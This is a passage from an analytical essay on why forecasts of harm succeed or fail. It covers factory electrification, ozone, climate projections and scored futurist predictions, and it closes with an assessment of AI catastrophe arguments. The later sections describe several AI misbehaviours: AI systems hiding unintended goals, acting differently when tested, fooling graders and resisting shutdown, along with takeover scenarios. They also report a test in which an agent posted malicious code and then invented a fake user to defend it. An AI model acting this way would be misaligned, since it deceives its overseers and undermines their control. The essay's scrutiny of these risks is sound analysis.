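All this took a long time, mainly because the old factories still worked and an owner who replaced a sound building full of shafts would usually have lost money. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that for about three decades manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

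Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to hire carefully and keep good workers. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors, but that estimate is based on a statistical association, and the same firms were making many other changes at the time.

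In a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) generalised from this history. He wrote that a technology with very wide uses needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits, which typically take decades to put in place. An investor in 1900 who expected electricity to transform manufacturing within five years would have been wrong, as would a sceptic in 1910 who concluded from the figures that it never would.

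Not every effect takes forty years, though. The delay came from what factories had to rebuild, and some harms require almost no rebuilding. Merton's bank failed in two days, without new equipment or training for the depositors. Before relying on delay, a forecaster should list what else has to change for the specific harm to happen, and how long each change would take.

### Why the speed of a trend matters

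Most protection starts late. People have to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and then build or pass something, and in the meantime their exposure to it keeps growing. The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real hazard. If exposure grows at a rate *g* a year and protection starts after *L* years, exposure has by then multiplied by

(1 + g)^L

Suppose a government takes two years to respond to a trend. If exposure grows at 2 percent a year, which is about as fast as world population has ever grown, it would rise by about 4 percent in that time (1.02² ≈ 1.04). If exposure instead doubles every nine months, it would grow to about 6.3 times its starting level (2^(24/9)), and the government would face a completely different problem.

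Fast growth also shortens the time people have to learn from small harms. Suppose a hazard first does noticeable damage at one level of exposure and becomes disastrous at ten times that level. If exposure grows 2 percent a year, it takes about 116 years to go from the first level to the second. If exposure doubles every nine months, it takes two and a half years, and people would spend much of that time working out what caused the first damage.

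The illustration may overstate the harm from a fast trend. Exposure isn't the same as harm, and the harm from each unit of exposure can fall as people gain experience. A fast trend may also attract attention sooner, which shortens the lag before people respond, or it may reach a limit and stop. The arithmetic shows only that a response fast enough for population growth could be far too slow for a faster trend.

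### Which mechanisms need time, prices or early harm

Substitution works only if the price rises before the damage is done and buyers have time to switch. Both conditions held for copper, but cod in the sea were free to take, so a rising price only encouraged more fishing. When a harm falls on people who are neither buying nor selling, there may be no useful price signal.

Everyday adaptation depends on harm being visible while it is still small and on people surviving the first failure. These conditions hold for a broken electronic door, but much less for a bank's corrupted accounts or for the wrong prenatal test results in 2000, which nobody noticed at first.

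Deliberate prevention can begin before any harm occurs, which makes it the most useful response to a danger that would arrive suddenly. But it needs time and somebody with a reason to pay for it. Y2K was unusually favourable on both counts because the deadline was known years ahead and companies stood to lose money from faults in their own systems.

The remaining mechanisms don't require anyone to respond to the danger, so they can operate even when a trend is fast and has no price. For example, a forecast that overestimates a failure rate is wrong whether or not anyone worries about the failures. But these mechanisms don't reliably make outcomes safer than predicted. A forecaster can underestimate a crucial number as easily as overestimate it, an opposing trend can stop, and somebody may supply the missing complement sooner than expected. Delay reduces the eventual harm only if people use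 the extra time to prepare.

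## Do predicted harms usually turn out milder than forecast?

The forecasts of famine, peak oil and Y2K are famous because the predicted disasters didn't happen, so we can't use them to estimate how often predicted disasters fail to happen. Other warnings were right, and in at least one case the damage was worse than anyone had predicted.

### Ozone: a forecast that was too mild

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a cycle that leaves the chlorine free to start again:

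Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 percent in 1976, 16 percent in 1979, and only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Anyone judging the case in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the alarm was exaggerated. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had forecast this drop, because the models left out reactions that release far more chlorine on the icy particles of polar clouds.

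The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated these gases and production grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, 17 percent of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67 percent by 2065. By 2060, the power of summer sunlight to burn skin has more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

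The later figures depend heavily on the assumed growth, a roughly twelvefold increase in production between 1980 and 2065. People would probably have cut back before then as skin cancers increased. Many Americans had stopped buying spray cans with CFCs even before their government banned most of them in 1978. But the projected loss by 2020 assumes much less growth and would already have been serious.

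The evidence that prevention worked is much better for the ozone layer than for Y2K, because the damage appeared first, then emissions fell, and then the ozone began to recover. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. One mild season proves little, because the hole varies a lot with the weather from year to year. But Wang (2026) reports in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* that the WMO's head expects a full recovery within decades.

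Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did. So experts underestimated both the harm and how well the treaty would work.

### Warming: good forecasts of temperature

Researchers have checked old global warming forecasts as a set, rather than picking out the memorable ones. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide behind them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added one from each of the first three reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for a total of 17, the oldest from 1970. They compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication to 2017, or to its end date if that came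 sooner.

A climate model can fail in two ways. Its physics may be wrong, or its authors may have guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran two tests. The first simply compared projected and actual warming over time. The second compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to each square metre of the Earth. They calculated

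implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Suppose a model expected forcing to rise by 2 watts and temperature by 1 degree, but forcing rose by 1.5 watts and temperature by 0.75 degrees. The model was too warm by a quarter of a degree, yet its physics was right, because both pairs of numbers give 1.85 degrees.

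Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test, meaning their gap from the measurements was small enough to be consistent with zero. Of the seven that failed, four were too warm and three too cool, so the errors did not strongly favour too much warming. Fourteen passed the second test. A few of the early models did well on the first test partly by luck. They left out the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

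The second test scores the link between emissions and temperature separately from the forecast of emissions. Forecasts of famine and shortage should also be scored this way, but they rarely are.

Forecasts of how warming would affect people have a more mixed record than forecasts of temperature itself. In 2005 the United Nations University warned of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. In 2010 nobody could identify them, partly because there was no agreed way to count them. But a heatwave in summer 2003 killed about 70,000 people in Europe, where few health services had a plan for one.

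### Hopes fail too

Pessimism alone does not seem to explain why forecasters get consequences wrong, because several famous hopeful predictions failed in the same way as Ehrlich's prediction of famine. The trend continued, but the predicted consequence did not follow.

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth depended on credit and commerce. If a German army looted the Bank of England, he wrote, the panic would ruin German merchants as well. The illusion in the title was statesmen's belief that war was profitable, and Angell thought war could easily happen as long as they held that belief. People often misremember the book as a prediction that trade had made war impossible.

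Others went further than Angell. In 1913 David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, wrote that the great European war would never come because the bankers would not find the money. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptical history of technological doom, describes a widespread belief at the time that humanity was leaving such wars behind. Trade between the European powers grew almost until the day war began. Angell's claim held up better, since even the winners ended the war deep in debt. The mistake was to assume that governments would act on their economic interests.

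After the First World War, hope gave way to fear of bombers. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly from the air. In 1937 British planners feared that German bombs might kill 600,000 people in two months. The bombing came, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in six years. Palladium estimates that the Second World War killed around 7 percent of Europe's people, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and concludes that Baldwin was wrong. European civilisation did survive, but the war killed more than 60 million people worldwide, so the case is weak support for ignoring exaggerated warnings.

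In his optimistic 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, with people sharing the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. Income per person in Britain and the United States is already within his range, despite a world war he had assumed would not happen. But full-time workers in Britain still work about 37 hours a week, down from about 48. People have also gained leisure by starting work later and spending many more years retired.

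Keynes saw the weakness in his own argument. He distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from the desire to be ahead of their neighbours. He conceded that people might never satisfy that desire, but assumed that the other needs would matter more.

Hopes that the internet would spread democracy failed partly because authoritarian governments adapted. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jelly to a wall. About 7 percent of the world's people were online then, and roughly three quarters are now, including more than a billion in China. The Chinese government filtered foreign sites, employed censors, and used the network to watch its citizens. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights, has recorded more countries losing freedom than gaining it every year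 since 2006. Too much else happened in those years to blame the internet for that, but democracy did not spread with the internet as predicted.

Adaptation can cancel a benefit as well as a harm. These cases suggest a different explanation for the failed alarms, that people overestimate what any single trend will do to society, whether they fear it or welcome it. The ozone hole and the financial crisis of 2008 are exceptions. Lists of failed alarms leave out mistaken reassurances, such as Ben Bernanke's statement in 2007, when he chaired the American central bank, that trouble in risky mortgages would probably have only a limited effect on the wider economy.

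### Scoring the futurists

Hand-picked examples, including these, cannot show how often forecasts of consequences fail. A better approach is to score every prediction a forecaster made.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of past predictions because he wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved any trust. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb, a small research firm, collected 475 files covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction and extracted every prediction related to technology. Scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous (which included near misses) and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time.

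Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the Big 3 "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The figures below come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones. The economy and culture column is the total minus the predictions about technology alone.

| Writer | What technology could do | Its effects on or through economy and culture | All |
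| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He was less impressed by Clarke, and thought Heinlein's record was really bad, with one success among 17 difficult predictions. He called the three writers' overall record fine, but admits this is a judgement call, because nobody knows what score a sensible person should get on questions like these.

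All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. This is the nearest that any of these studies comes to scoring trends and consequences separately, but a prediction about society can fail simply because the technology never arrived. Across the three writers, 51 percent of the predictions about technology were right, compared with 35 percent of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that every social prediction needed its technology to arrive and that this happened 51 percent of the time. The predicted social change would then have followed in 0.35 / 0.51, or about 69 percent, of the cases where the technology arrived. Finding the real figure would require pairing each social prediction with the technology it depended on. The scores also combine predicted harms with predicted benefits.

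A software engineer who scored the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists reached a much harsher verdict. He read predictions strictly as written, counted near misses as misses, and didn't score vague statements. The business writer Patrick Dixon had the best score on the list, at 10 percent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Some people with deep knowledge of the software industry did far better, and one scored around 50 percent, but the engineer had picked them from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison.

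Dixon's 1998 forecast is a small example of getting a trend right and its consequences wrong. He correctly predicted that telephone lines would become cheaper, but he concluded that homes would install many more of them, and people bought mobile phones instead.

The two reviews disagree less than their percentages suggest, because the reviewers scored different people by different rules. If near misses count as failures in Arb's data, Asimov drops from 44 to 35 percent, Clarke from 47 to 40, and Heinlein from 32 to 28. The harsh reviewer would also have thrown out some of Arb's successes as too vague to be wrong. When predictions are as loosely worded as most futurism, a percentage means very little without the scoring rule. An admirer of Kurzweil, for example, credited him with 86 percent, citing the same Wikipedia list of predictions on which he scored 7 percent under the strict reading.

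### Why failed alarms are easier to remember

Failed warnings are easier to remember than accurate ones because a confident expert and an embarrassing quotation make a good story. Accurate warnings often lead to regulations that nobody thinks about. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people so gradually that the public would hardly notice. Every country has since stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, the last in 2021, but few drivers today think of this as a prediction that came true.

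If people remember failed warnings more readily than successful ones, they will overestimate how often warnings fail. Suppose that 60 out of 100 serious warnings failed, and that the other 40 came true or prompted people to prevent the harm. If people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the rest, they will recall 30 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that 88 percent of warnings fail instead of 60 percent.

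A second kind of selection affects which forecasts the public hears about. Suppose ten researchers estimate the deaths from a coming hazard. Their estimates range from 40,000 to 200,000 and average 100,000, which turns out to be the actual toll. If newspapers print only the 200,000, the public later finds that the famous forecast was double the truth, although the researchers as a group were unbiased. Something like this happened with Y2K, where a forecast of severe recession made a better story than one of local power cuts. So the most famous warnings would probably turn out exaggerated even if typical ones did not.

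Hindsight makes failed forecasts look foolish. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Those he had told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than the others did. This *hindsight bias* makes it hard to judge a forecast fairly once the result is known. It can make us forget that Ehrlich's fears looked reasonable in 1968 and that the Antarctic ozone hole looked predictable only afterward.

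Surveys of past predictions can easily go wrong, as Palladium's history shows. It includes pollution among the predicted apocalypses that never came, on the grounds that industry proved able to clean up after itself, but it also notes that most wealthy countries passed laws in the 1970s requiring the cleanup. Those warnings therefore belong at least partly with the harms that were prevented. And because the article is about predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, it could not have included a correct one, since the article would not exist if civilisation had been destroyed.

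People who defend past alarmists can also select cases. One argument on internet forums is roughly that critics of new technologies and customs usually warned that these would destroy something the critics valued, and they were usually right. For example, people no longer recite long poems from memory, sing together in the evenings or let small children roam alone. On this view, the warnings look silly today only because later generations stopped caring about what they had lost.

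The argument has some merit, because whether a harm "came" can depend on whose values are used to judge it. But two objections from forum critics seem right. The first is that the examples are hand-picked, and that it is just as easy to list moral panics that came to nothing, such as the fear that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism. The second is that the losses are small. A correct warning about recitation is little evidence about warnings of mass famine, and sceptics of doom never claimed that new technology does no harm.

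### What a fair sample would need

A study able to answer the question in this section's title would have to meet several conditions.

- Somebody must choose the warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, for example by taking every forecast of harm in a set of government reports from 1975.
- The sample must also include reassurances and hopeful forecasts from the same sources, or it can't tell gloom apart from ordinary exaggeration.
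- Each entry must record the trend forecast, the impact claim, the date and any stated probability separately, so that scorers can count how often the impact followed when the trend held.
- The scores must measure how large the harm was. "Milder than forecast" is a claim about size, and a mark of right or wrong throws that information away.
- For each harm that failed to appear, scorers must estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted, preferably before they see how the answer affects the total.

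Nobody appears to have built such a sample. Hausfather and colleagues come closest to meeting the first and third conditions, but only for temperature. Arb collected predictions from its authors' writings whether or not they came true, but it did not pair trends with consequences or measure the size of any harm.

In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four were. This is a useful check on the critics' lists, but the study used a strict definition. An alarm counted as false only if regulators had acted on it and the danger then proved unreal, so baseless warnings that regulators ignored did not count. The study also started from alleged false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all warnings that prove false.

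The amount of work involved used to be a good excuse for the gap, since Arb's scoring took three authors about eight weeks, but it is a weaker one now. In a small trial in early 2025, *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* by Spicer used a language model to extract the predictions from an article by Asimov and score them. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Models have improved a great deal since, so the last condition is now harder to meet than the task of reading thousands of old forecasts. It would take a separate historical investigation of almost every case in which people acted.

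## How do AI risk arguments get from capability to catastrophe?

Warnings about AI have the same two parts as the warnings about famine and oil. The trend forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, and the impact claim is about what will happen to people as a result. Some writers leave a large gap between the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, asks why growing capabilities should concern anyone, and answers that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". That answer doesn't explain how greater capability would lead to harm, though the rest of the chapter describes ways it could.

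Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

- *Capability*: a system that can do something exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Deployment*: people use that ability widely, in ordinary products or at work.
- *Societal effect*: productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries measurably change.

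A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Full automation also requires deploying the machines, though some of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

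The gaps between stages can be long, as the history of electric motors in factories shows. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will follow the same timetable. Software reaches people over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Very capable systems might also help to deploy themselves. But the ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory.

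The gaps also matter more for some harms than for others. Mass unemployment would require many employers to replace workers with AI. But a criminal needs only access to a system to misuse it, and a system could escape its developer's control before it had any customers.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the links between capability and catastrophe in unusual detail. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. Power is useful for almost any goal, so he worries that such a system with the wrong goal would try to gain power.

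He divided this worry into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. An *existential catastrophe* is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Largely true |
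| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Largely true |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Partly tested |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Has not happened |
| 5. This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | Untested |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Untested |

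Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen in other ways. He stressed that the numbers were unstable. With low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Only premise 1 is a trend forecast, and it has done well. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic recently produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mathematics is part of scientific research, which is on Carlsmith's list, even if proving theorems doesn't bring much power by itself. Premise 2 also seems likely to hold, since companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

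The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site and then invented a fake user to defend it. This shows that a system people want to use can still behave very badly, but one test can't establish the premise's stronger claim that well-behaved systems are *much* harder to build.

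If premise 1 is certain and nothing else changes, the product becomes

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

or about 8 percent. The complete success of the trend forecast therefore adds less than three percentage points. Making premise 2 certain as well brings the total to about 10 percent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about premises 3, 4 and 5. It also follows that Carlsmith can hardly have gone above 10 percent in 2022 only because he expected faster progress. He must have become more worried about some of the links, or about other routes to catastrophe.

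The calculation wrongly keeps the later probabilities fixed. Carlsmith's 65 percent covered systems arriving at any time before 2070, and he took some comfort from having as long as fifty years to work on safety. If the systems are already here, people have had much less time to prepare, and there are more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. Both should raise the later probabilities. But the first systems to meet his definition may be much weaker than the ones he feared, which would let people learn from their failures.

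In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to assess the same premises. They agreed with Carlsmith that the capability was likely, and at 80 percent were more confident than he was about premise 1, but they gave the whole argument only 1 percent. They disagreed with him most, in proportion, about the consequences, giving premise 5 a probability of 5 percent where he gave it 40.

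Carlsmith takes the later premises seriously mainly because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. The miners and programmers who dealt with copper scarcity and two-digit years didn't face an opponent either.

He also gave good reasons for doubt. He expected several smaller failures to serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident, which would cost about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought the world might still respond effectively even after such an accident.

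### Do long chains of reasoning mislead?

People often find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied mistakes about the *conjunction rule*, that the probability of two things both happening can't exceed the probability of either one. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of people chose it, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011).

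Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. But *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts that people made the same kind of mistake when betting on sequences of dice rolls for $25, where the wording matters much less. Experts make this mistake too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, some professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures.

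A scenario of AI takeover with named companies and exact months could mislead readers in the same way. The objection has much less force against Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of his premises, so his estimate started at 65 percent and fell with each one he added. A story can also change someone's mind for a good reason, as long as they don't judge the story more likely than the general claim it falls under. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland had learned of a new way for relations to break down, and should have become a little more worried about a break in general.

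The opposite objection is that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, for an overall chance of less than 2 percent (0.5⁶). After Trump passed the first four, Yudkowsky pointed out that prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of passing the last two, compared with 25 percent by Silver's method.

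He thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways:

- Forecasters don't update enough. A world in which Trump has already won four stages is one in which Silver's picture of the voters was probably mistaken, so the remaining stages should look easier.
- They overlook other routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump never faced the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage, because he already had enough delegates.
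- They avoid extreme numbers. If each of six steps really has a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the whole chain has a 53 percent chance. A cautious forecaster who writes 70 percent each time gets 12 percent.

The superforecasters' answers hint at the same problem. Multiplying their median figures for Carlsmith's six premises gives about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave for the argument as a whole. (It is only a hint, because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products.)

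Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his chance of being frozen and later revived "ridiculous", and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agreed that these errors happen but argued that forecasters can avoid most of them by judging each step as if the earlier ones had come true, as he had done. He added that businesses regularly use this method to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and do much better than with a single guess. This is a good defence of the method, but a business can measure how many people pass each step, and nobody has such data on premise 5.

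Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He admitted that this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also noted that a single direct guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. Anyone using a chain like his should therefore also estimate the conclusion directly, and if the two results differ greatly, reconsider both estimates to see which needs more thought.

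### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", which tells a story almost month by month instead of giving a probability for each step. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and by the end of 2027 the company's systems are far more capable than people. The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government keep racing China and hand the systems more and more control, and the systems wipe out humanity by about 2030. In the other, people discover that a system has been deceiving them, slow down, and survive.

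Getting from automated research to the first ending takes at least four linking assumptions:

- Automating research keeps speeding up progress, and neither a shortage of chips nor slow experiments stops it.
- Training gives the systems goals that nobody intended, and the systems hide them.
- Fear of China makes the people in charge continue after they have seen warning signs.
- The systems gain control of enough factories and weapons that they no longer need people.

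The endings differ on the third assumption, so even in this frightening story deliberate prevention can work. By the conjunction rule, a story this detailed almost certainly won't happen exactly as written, but its assumptions don't depend on the dates. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI researchers, that will be evidence against the trend forecast, but only weak evidence about whether the same events could follow later.

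### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. "It" is superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) built with anything like current methods. The book deliberately gives no date. Its central claim, which is almost entirely about the link from capability to catastrophe, is that P(catastrophe | superintelligence) is close to 1. News of fast progress makes the warning more urgent but no more likely to be correct. The claim could still be shown wrong if somebody built superintelligence and people were fine.

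They rely on these assumptions:

- Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and the result can have drives that nobody chose. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to have children, only for people to invent contraception.
- Very few of those drives would leave room for people if something much more capable pursued them fully.
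- A superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity.
- People get only one try. They have to test a system while it is too weak to take over, and those tests have to predict what it will do when it is strong enough.

The last assumption matters most when comparing AI with the older alarms, because it rules out the trial and error that helped people cope with many of those problems. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and optimist, the pessimist supposes that two dozen things change once an AI becomes too strong to correct. Engineers might foresee three quarters of these changes, but some of their solutions would fail on the first attempt, and the other quarter would surprise them. The optimist asks whether this argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy again, this time by making survival look too unlikely.

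If 18 solutions must all work, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of success is 15 percent. But engineers good enough to get 17 right will probably get the 18th right as well, and a well-designed system might tolerate a few failures. The optimist points out that people on land build machines that work in aeroplanes and submarines. Those engineers could usually learn from crashes, though, and the two sides disagree about whether that will be possible with AI.

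### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's argument starts from a problem that researchers can already see. He helped to invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he means that AI systems would call the shots, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a single person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip", in words quoted by Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. (The line under the headline there, that AI will probably kill most of us, goes further than this. Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened.)

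The links in his argument are roughly these:

- Training rewards a high score, so systems learn to get the score, which is not always the same as doing what people wanted.
- Systems keep this habit as they become more capable, and get better at fooling whoever grades them.
- Tests don't reliably catch the problem, because systems can notice that they are in a test and behave differently, as he explained in a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.
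- A capable system could resist a shutdown by recruiting human allies, or by leaving the public unsure whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.
- Developers can't safely slow down when they see trouble, because their security is so weak that a rival could steal the models and race ahead.

Evidence for the first link is good and includes the fake user in the British test. The second and fourth links are extrapolations from systems that people can still switch off. The last is about institutions, which people could change. Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel might take six to twelve months. If they paused and nothing bad happened, his warning would be hard to tell apart from a false alarm.

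He gave Patel separate numbers for the next year. He put the risk of takeover closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and "significantly more" than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. On the current path, he saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence in the same period (transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that the probability of takeover given superintelligence is above 30 percent (0.1 / 0.33). That is much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but still alarming.

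His warning deserves more attention because he used to be an optimist. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. But the hundreds of mathematical results that helped change his view are a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner, and a much weaker reason to think it would seize control.

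### The case that people set the pace

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that capability drives everything else. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. A laboratory can speed up the first step, but the others depend on how quickly habits, training, laws and budgets change, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

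They also think that test scores exaggerate how close a system is to being useful. An AI that passes the bar exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, which is a small part of a lawyer's job. US hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a later study found that it missed two thirds of cases.

"AI as Normal Technology" disputes the arguments for catastrophe. It says that power matters more than intelligence, and that people decide how much power to give an AI system. It adds that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones, and its maker would lose customers. This argument relies on people and companies responding to failures as they ordinarily do.

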